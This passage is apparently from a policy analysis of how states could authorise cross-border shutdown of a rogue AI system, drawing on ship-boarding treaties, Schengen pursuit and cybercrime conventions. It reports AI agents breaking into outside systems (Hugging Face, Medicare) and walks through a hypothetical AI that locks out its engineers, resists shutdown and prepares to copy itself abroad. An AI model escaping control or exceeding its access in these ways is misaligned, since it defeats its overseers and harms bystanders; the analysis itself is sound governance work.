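| Harm to others | Delay at sea, danger on the road | Loss of service for everyone on the same machines |
| Undoing a mistake | Release and compensation | A restart, though an outage can do lasting harm |
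| Is the host a rival? | Rarely, under the existing agreements | Possibly |

**Place and state.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and its joint statement with OpenAI named the models on 21 July. The companies may have known earlier, but they were willing to help each other, and a hostile operator would not be. In a boarding case, the flag state only has to look up the ship in its register.

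An AI emergency may also involve several states. Suppose a Canadian developer's system is running under a Brazilian customer's account, on an American cloud company's machines in a Finnish data center. Foreign officers who want to enter the building need only Finland's permission. But Canada, Brazil and the United States can each give orders to a company under their own law, and any of those orders might stop the system without anyone entering the building.

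If the same system is running in five countries, Finland's permission covers only one of them. A boarding team with the flag state's consent can search the whole ship, but shutting down four of the five sites may achieve very little.

**Time.** The intruder at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. If a host state had four hours to respond before its silence counted as consent, the intruder would have taken about 650 more actions in that time. That is a lot of damage, but the whole incident lasted 27 times as long as the deadline. Noticing the intrusion early would have mattered more to responders than avoiding a slow legal procedure.

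IST also reported that, after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. In one of the three, software that a model had published ran on fifteen computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. The software was online for only about an hour, so even a two-hour deadline would have been too long.

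The severe cases might unfold more slowly. IST's earlier report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describes loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually. A gradual emergency would give governments time to ask for permission case by case. But by then hospitals, banks or power companies would depend on the system, so the host state would have more reason to refuse permission to switch it off.

**Distance and remote action.** Advance permission is useful at sea because the foreign cutter is alongside the suspect ship, while the flag state's nearest patrol boat may be an ocean away. At a data center, the host state's police can normally arrive in minutes, and the staff are already inside. Foreign officials' advantage is more likely to be information, such as which machines to stop and how the system has behaved elsewhere.

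Foreign officers are quicker only if they can send commands to the machines from their own country. Governments disagree about when this violates the host state's sovereignty. Drafters would be safer treating a remote shutdown by foreign officers as enforcement in the host state, and getting permission for it. The treaty would need to mention remote action explicitly, since words like "enter" and "board" do not clearly cover it.

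A cloud company may run a hospital's records and a rogue AI system in the same building. Officials could close the rogue system's account without affecting other customers, but if they aren't sure which account is responsible, they may have to cut the building's power, which affects every customer. Gruetzemacher thinks that in serious cases officials may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately because they can't identify the machines the system depends on.

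After a mistaken boarding, the ship can sail on and its owner can claim compensation for the delay. A data center shut down by mistake can also restart, but its customers may have permanently lost work, and a patient may have died during the outage. Compensation would also be harder to arrange because there could be thousands of claimants in different countries.

Germany lets French police drive across its border partly because the two countries already trust each other's police and courts. The United States and China, the main centers of frontier AI development, are rivals, and each would expect the other's officers to gather unrelated information once inside. A data center search could expose trade secrets, military files and the AI models themselves, while a ship search reveals cargo. Scher and colleagues expect that even parties to their proposed treaty may want to keep inspectors out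 of military and intelligence data centers, and they allow less intrusive checks there.

### What computer-crime treaties already arrange

Investigators have dealt with computers in other countries for decades, and governments have set up emergency contacts for these cases. The main treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, has about 80 parties, but China, Russia and India have not joined.

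Article 35 requires each party to name a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The contact point gives technical and legal advice, helps to locate suspects and collect evidence, and handles urgent requests to preserve data before someone deletes it. Under Article 29, preserved data must stay available for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting state time to formally request access.

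A party can also ask the host state to search a computer and seize or secure the data on it. Article 19 requires each party to give its own authorities the power to make data inaccessible or remove it. A host state could use that power to disable at least part of a system, but its own officers would do the work after receiving a request.

Article 32 is the only provision that lets investigators access data in another party's territory without asking its government. They may view data that is open to the public, and they may obtain other stored data if the person with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. The article gives them no right to change anything on the machine that holds the data or to stop it.

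The Second Additional Protocol, opened for signature in May 2022, provides for faster cooperation between countries in emergencies. Under Article 9, a contact point in one country can ask its counterpart in another for immediate help getting specified data from a service provider, without a full request for legal assistance. Article 10 provides for rapid legal assistance and requires parties to have someone available at any hour to respond to requests. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. An attack on a hospital would probably qualify, but nothing public suggests that the Hugging Face intrusion physically endangered anyone. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and did not yet have them in mid-2025.

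The UN General Assembly adopted a broader cybercrime convention on 24 December 2024. States began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. China and Russia were among the first, but the United States did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and it had fewer than forty by early 2026. Article 41 creates another round-the-clock contact network, which would eventually give some rival states a common channel for urgent calls.

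None of these treaties permits foreign officers to shut down a system in another state. The UN convention comes close to ruling this out, because under Article 5 it does not entitle a party to perform functions in another state's territory if that state's law reserves them for its own authorities.

The treaties also depend on a suspected crime. Their hacking offences require a person who acted intentionally, and an AI emergency may not involve one. Investigators could open a case while still finding out whether a human was behind the attack. If they found that nobody was, a cautious contact point might doubt that the treaties still allowed it to help.

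### The Emotet takedown of 2021

Taking down a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, is probably the closest existing practice to stopping an AI system in several countries at once. In January 2021, authorities from eight states took control of Emotet, a botnet used to break into computers and install other malware. Two EU agencies, Europol and Eurojust, coordinated the work of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine.

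The takedown took a long time to prepare. German prosecutors and federal police had opened their investigation almost two and a half years earlier, in August 2018. They had to map servers around the world and arrange for the police in each country to act at the same time, so that the operators couldn't rebuild the network from whatever was left.

Each state relied on its own legal powers. Dutch police used a national law that lets them hack into suspects' computers, and took over main servers in the Netherlands. German authorities seized 17 servers in Germany under their own criminal procedure. Authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others through mutual legal assistance, the ordinary system in which one state formally asks another to gather evidence. The official announcements didn't give the legal basis in the other countries.

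The police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a harmless replacement file. US authorities were careful to say that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the malware on a server overseas. The file reached victims in many countries that had taken no part in the operation, and lawyers in Germany questioned whether German law allowed police to alter private citizens' computers this way.

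The takedown shows that states can stop a distributed system together without letting each other's officers in, but that this can be slow when they prepare each case from scratch. Emotet was back by November 2021, ten months after the takedown, which supports Gruetzemacher's warning about what happens when a threat survives containment.

### Does speed make advance permission necessary?

Once an AI emergency had begun, nobody could spend two years preparing for it. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and recommends agreeing in advance on procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. Chatham House, a British think tank, also argues for arrangements made in advance so that states can act quickly. It suggests that a UN office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents without a new treaty.

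On this view, officials who wait for an incident will lose hours finding the right ministry and arguing about who may give the order. They will also negotiate under pressure, and a host state may suspect the other side of exaggerating the danger. A government can examine the terms more calmly before anyone has accused its companies of anything.

A government that signs in advance has to trust another state's judgment about an event that neither can yet describe. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US security officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack to shape the international response. An attack by a foreign intelligence service may look like one by a rogue system, and a host state that confuses the two could admit officers from the country that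 attacked it. The largest shutdowns Gruetzemacher discusses would need very firm evidence for the same reason, and he accepts that it may be impossible to get such evidence quickly.

Mistrust would also limit who signs. Scher and colleagues predict that, if governments merely asked for chips to be handed over for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Close allies are much more likely to grant advance permission, but they are also more likely to help immediately when asked, so their advance permission might save the least time.

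Rivals do have some common ground. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to regulate nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and that Xi Jinping recently warned in a speech against "loss of control" over AI. The article still rates the hurdles to international coordination as high. A shared fear of losing control gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to take each other's calls, but it would be a much larger concession for either to let the other's officers into a data center.

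The speed argument is strongest for measures the host state can carry out itself. If an emergency leaves twenty minutes to act, a foreign team that has to fly in will arrive too late, even with advance permission. A technician in the building could still act in time if someone had already decided who may call, what evidence the caller must give and who may order the shutdown. Permission for foreign officers would matter mainly where they could act remotely or where the host state had no one able to do the work.

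## An AI emergency tested against each model: which features carry over

To show how each of these arrangements would work, this section uses an invented case in which an AI system runs out of control at night and is about to copy itself to machines in other countries. AI systems have already broken into other computers and out of containment, but full escape remains hypothetical, as Sourbut explains in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026).

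Only a few authors have compared AI emergencies or cyber operations with older forms of cooperation between states. Judgments below that are not attributed to an author are inferences from the treaties and from how officers have used them.

### A hypothetical case, with times

A company in state A rents computing time on 40 servers in state B and runs an AI system on them. Other businesses use the same servers. All times are local to state B.

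- **00:30.** The company's engineers find that the system no longer obeys them. It has changed the passwords and contact details on their account and is preparing to copy itself abroad. They expect the first copies to leave at about 05:00.
- **00:40.** They telephone the data center. The night technician could cut off the servers in ten minutes, but he can't tell whether the caller is really the customer. He wants an order from state B.
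- **01:00.** State A's cyber agency asks state B's contact point for permission to act. Its officers can still reach the servers through a maintenance connection and would need 20 minutes to isolate them.
- **08:00.** The official who can decide for state B arrives at work.

Suppose the two states had adopted each arrangement for AI emergencies, changing only what the words refer to. Boarding and searching a ship becomes connecting to the servers and examining them. Detaining a ship becomes isolating the servers by cutting their outside connections while leaving everything on them unchanged.

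| Arrangement | Earliest start if a clerk acknowledges at 01:30 | Earliest start if nobody answers | What state A's officers may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express consent | About 08:15 | About 08:15 at best | Whatever state B permits |
| Four hours' silence after acknowledgment | 05:30 | Never | Examine |
| Two hours' silence after receipt | 03:00 | 03:00 | Examine, then isolate |
| State B's officer on duty in state A's control room | 01:10 | 01:10 | Whatever the officer authorizes |
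| Approval between command centers | 01:20, if someone who may approve takes the call | Not until someone answers | Whatever state B approves |
| Entry with immediate notice | 01:00, if the trigger fits | Doubtful | Follow, and perhaps hold |
| Urgent surveillance | 01:00, until 06:00 | 01:00, until 06:00 | Watch |

**Express consent** comes three hours after the copies start to leave. Office hours cause the delay. If the clerk woke an official at 01:30, the official could decide by 01:45. The official could also have state B's own people do the job, which would take one call to the technician. A flag state can rarely do this at sea because it needs a patrol boat within reach.

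**The four-hour rule**, as worded in the SUA Protocol, would let state A's officers in half an hour too late, and only to look. They would need further permission to isolate anything. A prompt reply could make matters worse, because if a clerk checks the address at 01:45 and confirms that the servers are in state B, he has answered the only question the deadline covers, and his later silence may never count as consent.

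**The two-hour rule** works better in the Mongolian version, where the two hours start when the request is received and officers may hold what they find. State A could begin at 03:00 and isolate the servers by 03:20, well before the copies leave. The clerk's confirmation would prevent this too, because Mongolia's deadline also covers only the first question. Under Belize's version, the two hours end at 03:30, and state A must then call again. If the clerk answers and says his superior is asleep, that apparently blocks the operation.

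**A host officer in the control room** can authorize isolation at 01:10, and the servers are cut off by 01:30. The shiprider model's advantage is this speed, which is lost if state B's officer works only during the day.

**Approval between command centers**, as in Micronesia's 2022 agreement, is nearly as quick if the person who answers has the power to approve. State A's officers could finish by 01:40. State B's duty officer could instead order the technician to take the servers offline, which could be done by 01:30 without letting State A's officers in.

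**Entry with immediate notice** has conditions that don't fit this case, although it looks fastest. Schengen pursuit requires a suspect caught in the act, a host authority that answers, and premises open to the public, which a data center is not. The Prüm Convention's danger rule doesn't ban entry to closed premises, but nobody in this case is in physical danger yet, and the rule's limit to places "close to the border" makes little sense for a remote connection.

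**Urgent surveillance** lets state A's officers watch from 01:00 but not intervene. If they have no authorization by 06:00, they must disconnect. By then they would have watched the copies leave for an hour and would at least know which countries to warn.

The ranking depends on the invented times. If the copies were due at 02:00, even the better two-hour rule would be too slow. If they were due at noon, ordinary express consent would be fast enough.

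### The German server in 2016

A real operation closely resembled entry with notice. In late 2016, the US military's Cyber Command wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. According to Smeets's *NATO Allies Need to Come to Terms With Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), the German government was given some form of notice but not asked for consent, which caused much frustration. Smeets knew of no other public case in which a state had disrupted activity on an ally's network.

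The two countries' defence ministries had already signed a memorandum in 2008 on monitoring and defending computer networks. Deleting files counts as a network attack, which the memorandum did not cover, so the operation did not explicitly violate it, though it may have violated German sovereignty.

Germany gives several neighbors' police the broadest pursuit rights that Schengen allows, so its frustration in 2016 probably came more from the lack of agreed terms than from a general objection to foreign officers.

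Smeets proposes that NATO allies agree in advance when they may carry out disruptive military operations against adversaries on each other's networks, how they will notify each other and which interests they will weigh. Although the proposal is about military operations, it is the closest published comparison to advance authorization for an AI emergency.

### Contact points

An incident in Australia shows that a message sent to the wrong inbox can wait a long time. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August.

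According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI emailed a public tip address at the agency responsible for Medicare at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

If OpenAI's email had been a request under a two-hour rule that starts on receipt, the deadline would have passed at 4:42 a.m., more than 33 hours before anyone read it. Under a four-hour rule that starts on acknowledgment, the clock could not have started until the next afternoon. The comparison is inexact, because OpenAI was reporting an old intrusion and did not request anything. In a live emergency it would presumably have telephoned, but it would have needed to know which number to call.

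Named contact points carry over with two changes. The person on duty needs the power to permit or order the isolation of an AI system, because acknowledging a request does little to stop the system. Companies also need to be able to reach the contact point, because they will often know about the problem before any government does.

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* also recommends named coordinators and fast channels, citing the 24-hour contacts in cybercrime treaties as a precedent. The SUA Protocol, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, requires each party to promptly report any change in its contact details, and this duty can stay as it is.

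### Joint exercises

The exercises that coast guards and police already hold carry over almost unchanged. In a tabletop exercise like Palau's, two governments could work through the case above in an afternoon and find out whether the night clerk has the authority to approve a request. The SUA Protocol also encourages its parties to develop standard procedures for joint operations.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a much larger drill in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, its plan for an international shutdown system. All advanced AI services would be switched off for five minutes every six months. ControlAI compares this with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test with an hourly message.

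The hotline is a better model for the contact point than for the shutdown. A test call is easy to make and immediately shows whether anyone answers. Shutting down every service as a test would disrupt the hospitals and businesses that rely on them, and few governments would agree to it before trying something smaller. They could start by making unannounced calls at 3 a.m. and isolating servers rented for practice.

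### What should trigger the permission

The SUA Protocol and the Schengen rules both depend on lists of offences. That requirement needs changing for AI, because an emergency may have no offender, and officials can't wait to find out whether there is one. The Prüm danger rule suits AI emergencies better because it applies whatever the cause. But it protects only people's physical safety, and an escaped system may already have spread copies of itself by the time it threatens that.

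*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's ability to cope. The definition also covers events in which officials only suspect AI involvement, so that they can act before they have forensic proof.

This test would suit a decision to call an international meeting, but it is a poor one at 01:00, because State B can cope with 40 servers by telephoning a technician. If permission starts only once no country can cope alone, it comes after the easiest moment to act.

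A narrow list of facts that the duty officer can check would work better. In the hypothetical case, those facts are that the servers are in state B, the logs show preparations for copying, and the company reports that it can't stop its own system. This report is a useful safeguard because a company has little reason to falsely announce that it has lost control. It is weaker evidence if state A's government might have ordered the company to make it.

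Smeets names factors for allies to weigh, including how imminent the threat is, whether the action is likely to work, and what else it might damage. Allies could sensibly settle these while writing the list, but they would be hard to debate by phone with a stranger during an emergency.

### Separate powers, in a different order

Boarding agreements treat searching a ship as a smaller intrusion than detaining it.

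In a data center the order should usually be reversed, with isolation first and examination later. Isolating the servers exposes none of the secrets that a search might, and the technician can undo it by reconnecting them. Separate permissions for separate steps still carry over, and deleting anything should need its own express consent, as the dispute over the German server suggests.

Isolation can still cause harm. If a hospital's appointment system runs on the same 40 servers, patients may suffer within hours. State B would want to know who else uses the machines before agreeing to treat isolation as the minor step.

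Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, makes a related proposal in an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. He argues that governments should set thresholds beforehand, and that providers could then take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access, isolating resources or suspending a program. Public authorities would lead anything further, and entering a third country's infrastructure would need government authorization.

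Under Baldoni's scheme, the technician in state B would not have needed to wait at 00:40 for an order. He would still have had to decide whether the caller was genuine, so the thresholds would need to include signs he can see for himself, such as data suddenly streaming to unknown machines.

### Placing a host officer with the foreign team

The placed officer was the second-fastest model in the hypothetical case, behind entry with notice, and had the clear authority that entry with notice lacked. The arrangement still needs changing, mainly because it takes so many people.

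A patrol ship needs a shiprider only while it is at sea. A control room runs 168 hours a week, so staffing one post takes at least five people working 40 hours each. If state A's companies rent servers in ten countries, the room needs at least 50 foreign officers, most of whom will never handle an emergency. They would have to understand both AI systems and their own country's law, and such people are scarce.

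The officer would also see less than a shiprider does. A fisheries officer on a US cutter can count the fish in the suspect boat's hold, but an officer in state A's control room would see the logs that state A showed him and might be unable to check them.

Micronesia's approvals from shore suggest that two states could get the benefits of a placed officer at lower cost by connecting their command centers and exchanging a few staff for training. A permanent officer makes sense mainly where one foreign host has a large share of a country's computing power.

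### The host's right to stop the action

State B would be unlikely to sign without a right to call off the operation. Under the Schengen rules, host states can call off a foreign pursuit on their territory, and this right carries over to an AI emergency unchanged.

An order to stop has less time to arrive in an AI emergency, however. A car chase may last half an hour, which leaves time for the order to reach the driver. State A's officers need only 20 minutes to isolate the servers, and deleting a file takes seconds. The right to order a stop is therefore most useful when the officers' first steps are reversible.

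State B also needs to be able to pass on the order without relying on the network under attack. European police have had similar trouble with radios that fail at the border. The European Commission mentions Europol's virtual command post as one remedy, because it gives surveillance teams secure real-time communication when they work in another country.

If state B orders the servers back online at 04:00 because a hospital needs them, the system may resume copying. Boarding teams seldom face this kind of problem, but a stop order creates it. State A would have no right to object, since the machines are in state B. The most it could do is show its evidence and ask state B to reconnect only the hospital.

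### Prompt reporting

After a boarding under the SUA Protocol, the state whose officers boarded the ship must promptly tell the flag state what they found. This duty to report carries over to AI emergencies, but there it needs to begin earlier and with the company.

OpenAI held back its findings on the Australian incident because it wanted to give the government a full account, and it later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). By then nearly three months had passed since the intrusion, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). If the company in state A had spent even one night preparing a full account, the copies would have left before anyone in state B heard about them.

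Australia has responded by putting the duty on companies. In November the government announced mandatory reporting and a new regulator (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). The official recommendation, however, is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

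Another recommendation is to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. In an emergency, a company that fears prosecution may call its lawyers before the contact point. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which could encourage this delay if the protections are weak.

The SUA duty also requires boarding officers to report evidence of illegal conduct that the treaty doesn't cover, which would cause trouble in a data center. Shared servers hold the files of other businesses, so officers could have to report far more than the few crates of cigarettes they might find on a ship. State B would probably prefer a rule that foreign officers may not keep or use unrelated data at all.

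### Compensation for mistakes

Schengen's rule on damage suits an AI emergency better than the SUA Protocol's. Suppose the engineers were wrong and the system was only running a scheduled backup. State A's officers have isolated the servers for seven hours, and 90 other businesses have lost an average of $4,000 each. Under the Protocol's model, each business would have to pursue a foreign government for its loss. Under Schengen's, the businesses would claim from state B in their own country's courts or offices, and state B would send state A a single bill for the $360,000.

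The feature still needs changing, because the harm could be far greater than damage to a vehicle. Schengen sets no ceiling on what the officers' state reimburses. An outage across a cloud region could cost more than state A was willing to risk, so its officials might hesitate in an emergency. The two states could agree on a ceiling, or state A could require AI companies to insure against such claims. Neither option has a close precedent in the boarding agreements, which deal with governments and where the shipowner is the likely victim.

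Liability without fault is worth keeping. State B's businesses did nothing to cause the loss, so state A should pay even for an honest mistake, though this seems harsh on officials who acted on good evidence. It also gives state B a reason to grant permission.

### Should a host state's silence count as consent?

Liberia and Panama accepted a two-hour silence rule, while no party appears to have taken up the SUA Protocol's four-hour option. Like the ship registries, a state with large data centers earns money from foreign customers, may know little about what they do, and has to worry that strict rules will send them elsewhere.

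A registry can also gain from publicly rejecting dangerous cargo. Panama's minister presented the 2004 agreement as a warning to weapons traffickers, according to the Arms Control Association. A host might hope for similar credit for promising that no uncontrolled AI system could hide on its servers.

The differences are larger. A Liberian ship may be thousands of miles from Liberia, with no Liberian officer nearby and little on board that Liberians depend on. A data center is on the host country's soil, minutes from its police, and may hold its citizens' medical records. The host would therefore give up more control than the ship registries did, since they could hardly have enforced the veto they gave up.

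In 1997, Barbados accepted silence as permission to search its ships beyond any territorial sea, but not as permission to act in its own waters. Schengen's rules on urgent cross-border surveillance also don't treat silence as permission on land, and the operation must end if the other state doesn't reply.

So a data center host is closer to Barbados as a coastal state than to Liberia as a registry. It also resembles the SUA parties in that a general option to grant advance permission would give it nothing in return for opening its servers. Liberia was at least bargaining with a powerful partner.

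Recent politics make acceptance even less likely. An article in Lawfare describes European worry about US power to cut off computing services through sanctions and export controls, and to reach data that US companies hold. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that states could use or withhold AI systems, networks and hardware to influence other countries. Governments with these fears want less foreign access to their servers, and a rule that admits American officers after two hours without a reply would add to those fears.

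States that have begun to prepare are also strengthening their own control. China is extending its emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework has four phases, from prevention to recovery, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that the mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. After the Medicare intrusion, Australia considered stricter oversight of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The published response does not offer other states access to Australian machines.

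A technical objection may be even stronger. An AI system that breaks into computers might block or delete messages to the contact point, whereas a smuggler on a freighter can't disconnect the flag state's telephones. State B's silence at 03:00 could therefore be caused by the emergency itself, and a rule that treated silence as consent would admit foreign officers just when state B was least able to supervise them. A hostile government could also exploit the rule by jamming the contact point and then sending a request.

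Supporters of a silence rule have two good replies. The first is that adversaries can take refuge in countries that refuse permission. Smeets argues that they will route operations through countries that are close to the United States but don't want it acting on their networks. An AI system, or the people running it, could likewise favor hosts that answer slowly. But they could also favor hosts that had not signed, so a rule among a few allies would remove only some of these refuges.

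The other reply is that attitudes can change after a disaster. Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international rules more often follow a systemic failure than foresight, citing the Chernobyl accident. The boarding agreements fit this pattern, as Liberia signed 14 months after the *So San* affair. A serious AI escape might make hosts accept terms they would reject today, though governments negotiating in a panic may also accept terms they later regret.

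Treating silence as consent doesn't work as a general permission for foreign officers, but it could work if silence triggered action by the host's own people. State B's law could require the data center to isolate the servers if the state's contact point hasn't answered within 30 minutes, and to keep them isolated until an official decides. In the hypothetical case, the technician would start isolating them at 01:30 and finish by 01:40.

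Liberia already lets a private company answer boarding requests in its name, and the CEPA proposal calls for giving providers narrow powers agreed in advance, so neither part of this idea is new. The arrangement would still need a way to confirm that the request is genuine when the government is unreachable. A code that state A and the data center had exchanged beforehand might work, if they kept it where the AI system couldn't read it.

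A two-hour rule for foreign officers might still suit a small state that hosts remotely run servers and has no cyber unit. Its most important similarity to Liberia is that it would have nobody nearby to send. It could permit the officers only to isolate machines that a company rents, and only at that company's request. State A would still have to show that the servers' other users could tolerate the interruption.
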